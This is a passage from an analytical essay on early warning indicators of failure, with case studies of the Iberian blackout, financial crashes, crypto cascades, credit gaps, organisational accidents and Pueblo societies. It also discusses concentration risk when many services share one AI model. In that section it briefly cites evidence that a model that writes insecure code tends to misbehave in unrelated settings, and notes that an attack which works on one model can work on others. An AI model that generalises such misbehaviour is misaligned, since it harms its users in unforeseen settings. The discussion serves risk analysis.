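| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of step with Europe.

The failure spread because high voltage caused the disconnection of equipment that was holding voltage down. Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When about 500 MW of them reduced output just after 12:32, they absorbed less and voltage rose. Protective devices then disconnected generators, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage for those still connected. Some of those devices acted at lower voltages than the rules required. Small rooftop systems, which the operators could not monitor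 or control, also disconnected.

Spain's power system had little margin for high voltage to begin with. Its 400-kilovolt (kV) network was allowed to run at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a plant could disconnect at a voltage that the rules still allowed. About 58 per cent of the capacity in Spain's shunt reactors was in use at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, and they had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, when voltages dipped during the oscillations.

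The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. They disconnect customers, and the lighter demand tends to push voltage up further. The cascade ended at the border, where the lines to France opened and in effect made the peninsula a separate module. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the voltage problems stayed largely within the peninsula, while frequency disturbances spread across the continent.

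### What the operators could have inferred

The voltage level gave little warning. By 12:32 it had settled below 420 kV, well inside the Spanish limit. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, the oscillations also violated none of the criteria in Europe's incident scale. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but a violation requires more than 30 seconds. The scale exists to classify incidents for reporting, and a threshold with a 30-second delay cannot warn of a collapse that takes 22 seconds.

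The oscillations were a real sign of slow recovery. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) puts their damping at 1 per cent, whereas Spanish procedures require 5 per cent. At 0.2 cycles a second, a disturbance takes about 55 seconds to halve with 1 per cent damping and about 11 seconds with 5 per cent.

Operators responded by reducing exports to France and switching in 11 lines in Spain, and the oscillations died down. But *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that connecting those lines worsened the excess voltage. In Rouco's simulations, one major substation could withstand the loss of 1,268 MW of generation at 12:30 before voltage collapsed, less than the 2,010 MW lost in the three large disconnections. It could have withstood the loss of 2,964 MW if the operators had not switched the lines and reactors after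 12:00.

If those figures are right, the operators restored the recovery rate but more than halved the margin to a different limit. Two large Spanish utilities, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the preliminary study that produced the figures, and both had an interest in who was blamed. The panel agrees, however, that the measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. Leaving the oscillations alone would hardly have been safe. The operators lacked a display of the second margin while they were restoring the first.

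Companies had also reported unstable voltages before the blackout on 28 April, on 31 January, 19 March, 22 April and 24 April. Rouco found that plots of voltage alone were uninformative, but that a measure of how quickly voltage changed clearly distinguished 22, 24 and 28 April from a calm day in May. This is useful evidence that the grid was weak, but poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the day of the blackout, because there was no blackout on 22 or 24 April and Rouco devised the measure afterwards. A fair test would calculate the measure for every day of the year and count how many days it flagged.

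The strongest evidence available before the blackout concerned the grid's structure. Operators could know the gap between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnected, which reactors needed switching by hand, and which plants did not respond to voltage. They also knew how few conventional plants were running. A Spanish government committee counted 11 thermal units at 12:30 and found that number on no other day that year. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that another unit replaced it overnight, but that the Spanish operator's security checks found no need for a replacement during the rest of the day.

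*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) observes that studies of cascading outages usually follow overloaded lines, which were not the main problem in this blackout. The choice of structural indicator also matters. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. They also showed that much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating machines, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe, although some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

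The Spanish operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants' voltage control and was waiting for regulators to approve a new rule, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). This warning came far more than 22 seconds ahead, and it came from reading the rules rather than analysing fluctuations.

### Indicators of structure

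A structural indicator compares a system's exposure with its protection. It needs an inventory rather than a long time series, and it can be informative even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Each route to failure calls for a different comparison:

| Route to failure | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ordinary swings with the distance to the edge | Voltage swings of tens of kV, against a gap of 0 to 5 kV between the permitted limit and disconnection |
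| Rapid change | Speed of change with speed of response | Voltage rising within seconds, against reactors that staff switch by hand |
| Single shock | Largest plausible loss with spare capacity | 2,010 MW of lost generation, against a simulated margin of 1,268 MW |
| Contagion | Largest exposure with the buffer against it | A loan of 6 to one borrower, against capital of 4 |
| Common cause | Number of services on one supplier with the number that could switch | Many products built on one AI model |

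These comparisons indicate whether a failure could spread and roughly how far, but not when. That is often enough to decide whether to add a buffer. They also depend on a complete inventory, which can be hard to get. Even after the blackout, the panel had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies.

### Many services on one AI model

The AI market has the kind of structure such an inventory should reveal. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes it as increasingly concentrated, with a few frontier models and datasets dominating.

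Suppose 100 public services each use AI, and each suffers a serious AI failure on one day in a hundred. If their failures are independent, at least one service fails on 63 per cent of days, but it is extremely rare for even ten to fail on the same day. If they all use the same model and fail only when that model fails, none fail on 99 per cent of days and all 100 fail on the other 1 per cent. In both cases, an average of one service fails per day, and each service works on 99 per cent of days. Someone looking at each service's reliability record separately therefore could not tell the two cases apart, but could do so from a list of which model each service uses.

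A simple measure of concentration is the chance that two services picked at random use the same model, which is the sum of the squared market shares. For shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, it is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. The result depends on what counts as the supplier. If three vendors with equal shares all build on the same model, concentration is 0.33 for vendors and 1 for models. A regulator would have to repeat the calculation for models, cloud hosts and any other layer in which one fault could affect everyone.

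Using several models reduces the risk of total failure by less than it would if they failed independently. If five models each failed independently on one day in a hundred, all five would fail together on one day in ten billion. But Kolt and colleagues point out that an attack that works on one model can also work on others with a similar architecture. If such an attack succeeded against all five on one day in a thousand, they would fail together ten million times as often. The results of trying the same attacks and difficult cases on every model are therefore a better indicator of this risk than the number of models.

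Kolt and colleagues also cite evidence that a model that misbehaves in one setting, for instance by writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in apparently unrelated settings. A fault that one customer discovers may therefore be relevant to customers who use the model quite differently. Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in a way that arguably amounts to large-scale harm and overlooks how risks spread between connected systems. They argue that the degree of connection is central to assessing systemic risk, and that a system in a closed setting is likely to pose less of it.

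Sharing a model also has advantages, because its provider can correct a fault once for everybody and a widely used model may receive more testing. Whether concentration is dangerous depends heavily on what the services can do when the model fails, and spare capacity matters more than the number of nominal alternatives.

Suppose one provider handles 60 per cent of demand and two others handle 20 per cent each, with room for a quarter more than their usual load. If the largest provider fails, the others can take on only one-sixth of its load, or 10 of the 60 percentage points. If every customer's software switches automatically, the surge could overload the remaining providers and turn a common-cause failure into a cascade. Each customer's contingency plan may look sound because it leaves out the other customers' need for the same capacity on the same day. The benefits office has the same problem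 if it plans to borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring office that uses the same tool.

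## Warning signals before financial crashes

A shortage of data weakened many of the tests on living systems, but financial data are plentiful. Exchanges record prices minute by minute, and the Dow Jones index of American shares has more than a century of daily values. Markets are still a demanding test, because traders watch the same data and profit from any pattern they find. If a fall on Monday reliably meant another on Tuesday, traders would sell on Monday and the pattern would disappear.

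Autocorrelation is hard to interpret in financial markets. Daily returns, the percentage changes in price, have an autocorrelation close to zero because traders exploit predictable patterns until they disappear. The price itself behaves roughly like a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable change. A random walk has no equilibrium to return to, so its recovery rate is always zero, and the theory, taken literally, would put the market permanently at a tipping point. Analysts therefore subtract a moving average from the price and study the remainder. For a pure random walk, the autocorrelation of that remainder depends only on the length of the average, and is 0.84 for a 10-day average and 0.97 for a 50-day average. The level of autocorrelation therefore reveals little about resilience, and only a change in it could be a warning.

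### The claim that crashes are critical points

The best-known argument that crashes are predictable comes from the physicist Didier Sornette and co-authors. In *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000), Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette suppose that traders imitate the few people they know. Traders normally disagree, so buying and selling roughly balance. As imitation strengthens, larger and larger groups agree, until everybody may try to sell at once.

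In the simplest version, the chance of a crash per unit of time, h, feeds its own growth:

dh/dt = Ch^δ

Here C is a positive constant and δ is greater than 2, which makes h infinite at a critical time. Investors stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash. If a crash would cut the price by 20 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each day, the price must rise by 0.2 per cent a day. The price therefore rises faster as h increases towards the critical time. If the network of traders is also hierarchical, the price oscillates around this rising curve, and each oscillation is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. For 1987 the fitted ratio was 2.0, so a peak 16 months before the critical time would be followed by peaks 8 and 4 months before it. An analyst estimates the critical time by fitting the curve to past prices.

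Johansen and colleagues fitted the curve to the eight years before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and it put the critical time within two weeks of each crash. They then tried 50 randomly chosen periods of similar length. Six gave a comparable fit with similar parameters, and all six came before the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. This test is their best evidence because it includes ordinary periods. But the method produced several possible dates for each crash, even with data up to the last moment, and it was far off for the 1962 crash.

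Forecasts made in advance have been less impressive. In September 1997 supporters of the theory registered a prediction of market turmoil for the end of October. American shares then had their largest daily loss since 1987, but there was no real crash. Johansen and colleagues consider this consistent with their model, which allows a crash to come before the critical time or not at all. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1998) discloses another forecast, of a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of May 1995. According to *Reply to Johansen's comment* (2002), even Johansen later described what happened as a smooth decline. The theory is very hard to refute because it can accommodate an early crash, a slow decline and no crash at all.

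The fit before 1987 also depends heavily on data from the final year. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001) reports that the oscillations were not statistically significant in data from 1980 to 1986 alone. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, note that the curve has seven adjustable parameters and that some studies have found the same pattern in pure noise.

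Other researchers looked for critical slowing down itself. *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) reports slowing down and flickering in the main share indices of Warsaw, Frankfurt and New York. All three cases come from the worldwide crisis that began in 2007, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016) examined the same crisis on ten European exchanges and in the United States. Their results were mixed and depended on the series they used.

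### A century of share prices

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) ran a broader test. They studied the Dow before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other indices (two American, one German and one British) before the more recent of these crashes. For each crash they took about four years of daily prices, ending at the market's peak, which was at least a month before the crash. They applied the standard procedure with 500-day windows, measured the trend in each indicator over the final year, and repeated the calculation with more than a million combinations of settings.

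Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none before each crash, but variance rose strongly before all four crashes in the Dow. Guttal and colleagues explain this as escape by chance, using a version of the cubic equation in which the shocks grow stronger while the recovery rate stays the same. Their explanation fits the data, but flat autocorrelation is weaker evidence against a tipping point in a market than in a lake, because traders would tend to remove any rise in autocorrelation from prices even if the market were losing resilience.

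Rising variance was not a precise warning signal either. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes in which variance rose very steadily. Nine came before a crash or a lesser economic crisis, and seven were false alarms. One of the nine began more than four years before the 2000 crash, and another ended more than two years before the 1929 crash. Only seven of the 16 episodes began within a year before a crash or crisis.

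Guttal and colleagues also say that a warning signal came before every known crash, but this depends on which crashes are counted. Johansen and colleagues include the fall of 1962, when shares lost about 30 per cent in three months. Guttal and colleagues do not list it, and they class the nearest strong rise in variance, which ended in April 1961, as a false alarm.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used a stricter statistical test. They examined six series before four crises: Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. The series included share indices, a measure of credit risk between banks and a measure of expected volatility. For each series they analysed the last 200 and 500 trading days before the crisis, which gave 12 trends in autocorrelation.

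A conventional test found all 12 trends significant at the 1 per cent level, although nine of them were falling. That test ignores the overlap between windows, so Diks and colleagues shuffled the daily returns to create 1,000 artificial price histories for each case and counted how often these produced a rise as strong as the real one. Only the rise before Black Monday remained significant (P = 0.045), and only with 200 days of data. With 500 days, autocorrelation fell before the same crash.

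Diks and colleagues ran 36 tests, including those for standard deviation and for mutual information, a broader measure of how much each value depends on the one before. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. One was the Black Monday result, and the other was no longer significant after they corrected for a change in the distribution of the data. Standard deviation was no more reliable. Before the 2008 crisis, the American S&P 500 index showed a rise in standard deviation over the longer period but a fall over the shorter one.

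More recent tests also found little evidence of warning signals. Nayar and Islam, who work for a financial technology company and propose a rival indicator, found no trend in autocorrelation before falls of 20 per cent in individual American shares between 2019 and 2024. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports that, in daily orders from retail investors, autocorrelation and variance predicted changes in market behaviour barely better than guessing. But its windows held only 20 days, which gives an autocorrelation near zero a standard error of about 0.22, so the test could detect only the largest changes.

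### Seven cryptocurrency cascades

Share indices may be the wrong place to look for warning signals. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), an independent study published in July, examined perpetual futures, a market with a known mechanism for collapse. These contracts let traders bet on a price, often with borrowed money, and have no expiry date. When a trader's losses use up too much of the deposit, the exchange closes the position by force. If the trader had bet on a rise, this means selling, which lowers the price and can trigger more forced sales. On 10 October 2025, after an unexpected announcement of new American tariffs on China, such a cascade closed positions worth more than $19 billion within hours.

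The study covers seven Bitcoin cascades between 2022 and 2025. It uses prices for every minute and, for every five minutes, figures such as open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) and the ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept the prices on offer. For each variable, Garcia Seuma tried 39 combinations of settings and counted how many showed a significant rise in autocorrelation during the one to three days before the cascade:

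| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Buy/sell ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% | 74% |

Garcia Seuma first examined the October 2025 cascade, in which autocorrelation rose in open interest and the buy/sell ratio but hardly at all in price. This suggested that warning signals appear in borrowing and order flow. The August 2024 cascade, examined next, showed the reverse, so a conclusion based on the first case alone would have been plausible but wrong.

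Price gave a signal in five of the seven cascades and almost none in the other two, in February and October 2025, both of which followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests two types of cascade. In one, trouble builds up over hours or days, so the price has time to slow down. In the other, news arrives too fast for the market to show any approach to instability.

This agrees with the theory, but Garcia Seuma presents it as a hypothesis based on seven cases that needs testing on new ones. The April 2025 cascade also concerned tariffs but did show a price signal. It counts as a gradual case because traders knew the date of the announcement in advance. If the cascades had been sorted into types before anyone saw the results, the chance of picking the two without a signal by luck would have been 1 in 21, but that figure does not apply when the sorting is done afterwards.

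The percentages may also make the price signal look stronger than it is. In August 2024 the median Kendall's tau for price was 0.05, a very slight rise. The study doesn't show how often the same signal appears in price on ordinary days, and its windows overlap, as they did in the study by Diks and colleagues.

Garcia Seuma did compare one other pattern, a fall in the variance of the buy/sell ratio, with ordinary periods. The variance fell before all six cascades with data, the opposite of what the theory of slowing down predicts. In four of the six, the fall was stronger than in 95 per cent of 300 ordinary periods. This is good evidence of a real tendency, but the pattern would make a poor alarm. Checking once a day from 2022 to 2025, with the threshold set at that level, would be expected to produce about 73 false alarms and four correct ones.

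### Credit and property prices

Banking supervisors have had more success with the credit-to-GDP gap, which does not rely on critical slowing down. The gap is the difference between household and company debt as a share of GDP and the long-term trend of that share. If debts equal 150 per cent of a year's GDP and the trend is 138 per cent, the gap is 12 percentage points. The reasoning is that when lending grows much faster than income for several years, borrowers become less able to repay and banks more exposed to a fall in property prices.

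The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the values g that minimise

Σ(y_t − g_t)² + λΣ[(g_{t+1} − g_t) − (g_t − g_{t−1})]²

where y is the actual ratio in each quarter. The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends, so a larger λ gives a straighter trend. Studies of the ordinary business cycle set λ at 1,600. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and λ has to grow with the fourth power of that ratio, which gives roughly 400,000. Supervisors recalculate the trend every quarter, using only the data available at the time.

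Basel III, the set of international banking rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, uses the credit-to-GDP gap to guide how much extra capital banks should build up in good times. The suggested amount is zero for gaps below 2 percentage points and rises to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 or more. National authorities can set a different amount. Under the rules, the warning should come at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks need time to raise capital.

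*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) compared six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, using the same measure as the beehive study, the area under the curve. The credit gap was the best single indicator from two to five years before a banking crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income borrowers spent on servicing debt did better. Property price growth alone was less reliable than either, but earlier research found that adding a gap for asset prices makes the credit signal more precise. Several central banks monitor property markets alongside credit. An International Monetary Fund paper cited in *Unveiling Early Warning Signals of Systemic Risks in Banks* (Song and Li, 2023) found share and property prices useful in emerging economies, where the credit gap performs less well.

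Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that credit spreads, the extra interest that markets charge riskier borrowers, signal distress as it happens. Spreads can therefore help a supervisor decide when to let banks use their extra capital, but the signal comes too late to guide when banks should build it up.

This record has limits. Most countries had two crises or fewer, and the 2008 crisis hit many of them together, so there are fewer independent cases than one would expect from the number of countries. In addition, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis work for the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that chose the indicator.

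Most criticism concerns the trend. As Denmark's Systemic Risk Council explains in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, nobody can observe the level of credit that an economy's structure justifies, and the trend is a substitute for it. Four problems follow:

- **Revision.** New data can change the estimated trend for past quarters considerably. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that a trend calculated with hindsight would have predicted crises no better, except less than a year ahead.
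- **Starting point.** In simulations, starting the data five years later often changed the gap by several points even a decade on, so they advise against using it with less than ten years of data.
- **Long booms.** If credit grows quickly for long enough, the trend catches up and the gap closes while the debts remain. The Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008.
- **Recessions.** If GDP falls by 5 per cent and debts stay the same, a ratio of 150 per cent becomes 158 per cent, and the gap widens although nobody has borrowed more.

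Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that the filter can also create movements that are not in the data, and that the proposed alternatives have their own problems.

### Why the slower indicator does better

No study here tested the credit gap and the generic signals on the same events, and a banking crisis is not the same as a market crash. Even so, one reason to expect the gap to be more useful is that debt changes slowly. A trader who sees a pattern in prices can act on it within seconds and so erase it, but households and companies need years to pay down their debts, even if everyone knows the total is too high. Publishing the gap can still change behaviour, and a successful policy response would weaken its link with later crises.

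The second reason is the length of the warning period. Crises in a given country come about once every 20 to 25 years. Suppose an indicator is on in two of the three years before each crisis and in a tenth of all other years. Over 22 years it would be on correctly for two years and wrongly for 1.9, so an alarm would be right about half the time. The crypto alarm has a lower false alarm rate, at 5 per cent, but would be right only about one time in 20 because the days just before a cascade are so rare. Being right half the time is enough to justify a capital requirement that costs little and that a supervisor can relax later, but not enough to justify closing a bank.

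Where people adapt to what they see, it is therefore better to monitor slow accumulations that lead to failure in a known way. In the benefits office, one such measure would be the number of AI recommendations per hour of experienced caseworkers' time. Staff could not easily reverse a long rise in that number, because training a caseworker takes months. The Dutch case shows how managers could still misread it if they compared each month with a trend from recent years, because a workload that had grown steadily for a decade would look normal. They would also need a fixed limit, based on how many recommendations a caseworker can check in an hour.

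## Warning signs in organisations and states

Debt is a useful warning indicator partly because banks record it. An organisation can use up its safety margin as slowly as debt builds up, but its accounts do not show the loss, and a plant may have a perfect safety record until the day of an accident. Research on industrial accidents has mostly focused on why the margin shrinks and why an organisation's staff do not notice.

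### Accidents built into the design

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some systems will have serious accidents whatever precautions people take. Systems are prone to these accidents when they have complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. Coupling is tight when a process, once started, must finish within a certain time, according to a summary of the book by AHRQ, a US health agency. In a system with both, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

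Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in which four separate failures interacted. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes the resulting dilemma for managers. They need operators who can act at once on their own judgement when surprises occur, but they also need central control because tight coupling means that each operator's actions affect everyone else's work.

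Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart during its launch in 1986. Its booster rockets had a second O-ring seal in case the first failed, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

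Perrow's theory does less well at predicting which industries are dangerous. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the riskiest group, but airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. It puts manufacturing and mining in safer groups, although refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have used how often some systems failed to judge how tightly coupled they were, which would make the argument circular.

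Leveson and colleagues recommend examining the design of each system instead of classifying whole industries. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, although it looks tightly coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The useful indicator is therefore the time between an error and its consequences. In the benefits office, there is no time to correct a wrong decision that stops a payment overnight, but a two-week delay would allow some.

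### Drift under cost pressure

A safe design can become unsafe as people change how they work. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first, and workers find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary. A safety campaign counters these pressures only while it lasts.

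People may not notice this drift if the system has several defences, because losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a ferry sinks only if three independent defences fail on the same crossing, and each fails on one crossing in 100. All three then fail together on one crossing in a million. If the crew stops using one defence, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. But a company that makes 1,000 crossings a year would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a year without a sinking, and might conclude that the defence was unnecessary.

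Real defences are seldom independent, because the same cost pressure can weaken all of them. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, to decisions about the ship's design, cargo and passenger numbers, the harbour, and the timetable. Different people in different places made these decisions, each trying to do their own job cheaply, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if one error had not set off such an accident, another probably would have.

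The evidence for drift comes largely from investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the same weakness as other studies of known collapses. It does not show how many organisations drift and then correct themselves, or stay close to the boundary for decades. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which shows that the explanation is coherent but not how common drift is.

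Rasmussen argues that widening the safety margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He prefers to identify the boundary, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. The benefits office could display its fixed limit on recommendations per hour beside the current rate. Each defence also needs to be measured separately, because the final outcome can look good long after one defence has gone.

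### When anomalies become normal

People sometimes see a warning sign and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, and foam had broken off the external fuel tank on flights before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Foam from the tank's left bipod ramp had come off on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003). A few days after Columbia broke up, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

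Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes it to production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, although a few safe returns are weak evidence that the damage was safe. If a type of damage destroyed one in ten of the shuttles that had it, ten damaged shuttles in a row would still return safely about 35 per cent of the time.

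Vaughan's case is stronger because the same pattern came before two disasters 17 years apart. The accident board agreed with her, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report, so the board's agreement adds less support than it seems to. Both cases also come from one agency, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the anomaly that mattered from the many that did not. An organisation can reduce the hindsight problem by writing down the acceptable limit before an anomaly occurs and recording every later decision to relax it. The number of relaxed limits is then a warning indicator that nobody has to reconstruct after an accident.

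### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety to five habits. Staff constantly look for signs of failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let the people with the most relevant experience decide. The first two habits directly counter the normalisation of deviance.

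This research has the opposite selection problem to the study of disasters. It began with organisations known to be safe, so it cannot show that dangerous ones lacked the same habits. Leveson and colleagues also question whether the systems were as tightly coupled as the researchers assumed. The carriers, for example, operated in peacetime, when they could delay or divert aircraft. Either good habits or looser coupling could therefore explain the organisations' safety record.

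Near misses do not settle the dispute either. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many alarming incidents in the handling of nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same incidents could be evidence either that people were lucky or that the defences worked well.

### Near misses as a warning indicator

The idea that small incidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies inferred that preventing small accidents would prevent disasters.

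Counts of minor incidents can warn of major accidents only if both have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a low rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tower from overflowing with fuel. Among airlines, the relationship may even be reversed. In 2000 Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported that US carriers with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths.

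Near misses are more informative when they involve the same hazard as the feared accident and get past some of the same defences. The space shuttle's O-ring erosion did both, but it showed only that the hazard was real. To estimate the likelihood of a disaster, engineers would have needed to know how often such erosion would burn through both seals.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents, because it depends on how willing people are to report them. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office come across 200 serious AI errors in one year and report 10 per cent of them. The next year, the tool improves and they come across only 100, but a new manager promises not to punish anyone for reporting, and they report 40 per cent. Reports double from 20 to 40 even though the number of errors has halved. A manager rewarded for reducing the number of reports could do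 so by making staff afraid to report errors.

Managers can separate the two effects if they have another way to estimate the reporting rate. They could plant 50 errors each year and count how many staff report. If staff reported five in the first year and 20 in the second, the estimated reporting rates would be 10% and 40%. Dividing the number of reports of real errors by these rates would give estimated totals of 20/0.10 = 200 and 40/0.40 = 100. The estimate fails if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Without such a check, the content of near-miss reports is more useful than their number, because a single report can reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. The same caution applies to counts of AI incidents.

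### Eight centuries of Pueblo timber

Historians and archaeologists can study societies that went from growth to collapse, but they rarely have yearly data. The Pueblo farming societies of the south-western United States are an exception, because tree rings in their building timbers show the year each tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses these dates to look for critical slowing down between AD 500 and 1300.

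Building activity rose and collapsed repeatedly, and the collapses coincided with changes in settlements, architecture and pottery. The researchers applied the standard procedure to the record before five such transformations, usually with 60-year windows. Autocorrelation rose before all but the last. When the researchers compared each rise with 1,000 randomised series, the combined probability of the results arising by chance was 0.0038. The results held up under many choices of window and smoothing, and variance also rose.

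Drought alone does not explain the pattern. The researchers used tree rings to estimate how much of the region could grow maize each year, and found several severe dips that were not followed by a collapse. They suggest that shortages, inequality and violence gradually weakened people's attachment to the existing order, so that unrest after a bad harvest took longer to fade. Independent evidence of growing violence towards the end of three periods fits this account. Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, likewise says of states in general that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers" (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

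The combined P value comes from Fisher's method, which tests whether chance could explain a set of results together. A low value is a reason to doubt that all the rises were due to chance, but it does not establish that resilience fell in each period. Five results of P = 0.075, for example, would combine to about 0.004, even though none is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Inferring social resilience from felled trees is harder. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that tree-cutting does not straightforwardly measure attitudes, but argue that insecurity and unrest would still affect it in some way. However, they looked for signals during phases when building was increasing, and this growth could raise both indicators without any loss of resilience. When archaeologists have only a few timbers from each year, chance has a large effect on the count and hides the similarity between one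 year and the next. As the counts grow, chance matters less and the similarity becomes visible.

Suppose the true rate of building always varies by 30 per cent around its trend, with a constant lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, and the surviving timbers are a random sample. The measured values would be:

| Average timbers per year | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 275 |

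Both indicators rise strongly even though the society recovers from disturbances exactly as fast as before. Removing the trend does not remove this effect. The randomised series do not test for it either, because they do not reproduce noise that changes as building grows. The numbers are invented, so they do not show that this happened in the Pueblo record. A researcher could check the record by randomly discarding timbers from the busy years until every year had a similar average, then repeating the analysis.

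The study also includes no growth phases that ended without a collapse, so it cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate. The exception was the most serious case. In the late 1200s the whole remaining farming population left the northern part of the region. Autocorrelation and variance had moved erratically for decades beforehand, so anyone waiting for a clear rise in autocorrelation would have had no warning. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to drought and outside pressures, though they add that the short record may have been too noisy to show a clear trend.

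### Two Pueblo regions compared

Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, had already looked for warnings of the same departure in a different kind of data. They compared Mesa Verde, which its people abandoned, with Zuni, where people stayed but moved from scattered small buildings into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms between about 1260 and 1300. Their data were too coarse to calculate autocorrelation, so they measured how much settlements varied in size in each 50-year interval.

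This variation rose before both changes and reached a higher peak at Mesa Verde. Public plazas became much more varied in size only at Mesa Verde. Spielmann and colleagues conclude that inclusive religious and political institutions helped Zuni manage the change, while factions made matters worse at Mesa Verde.

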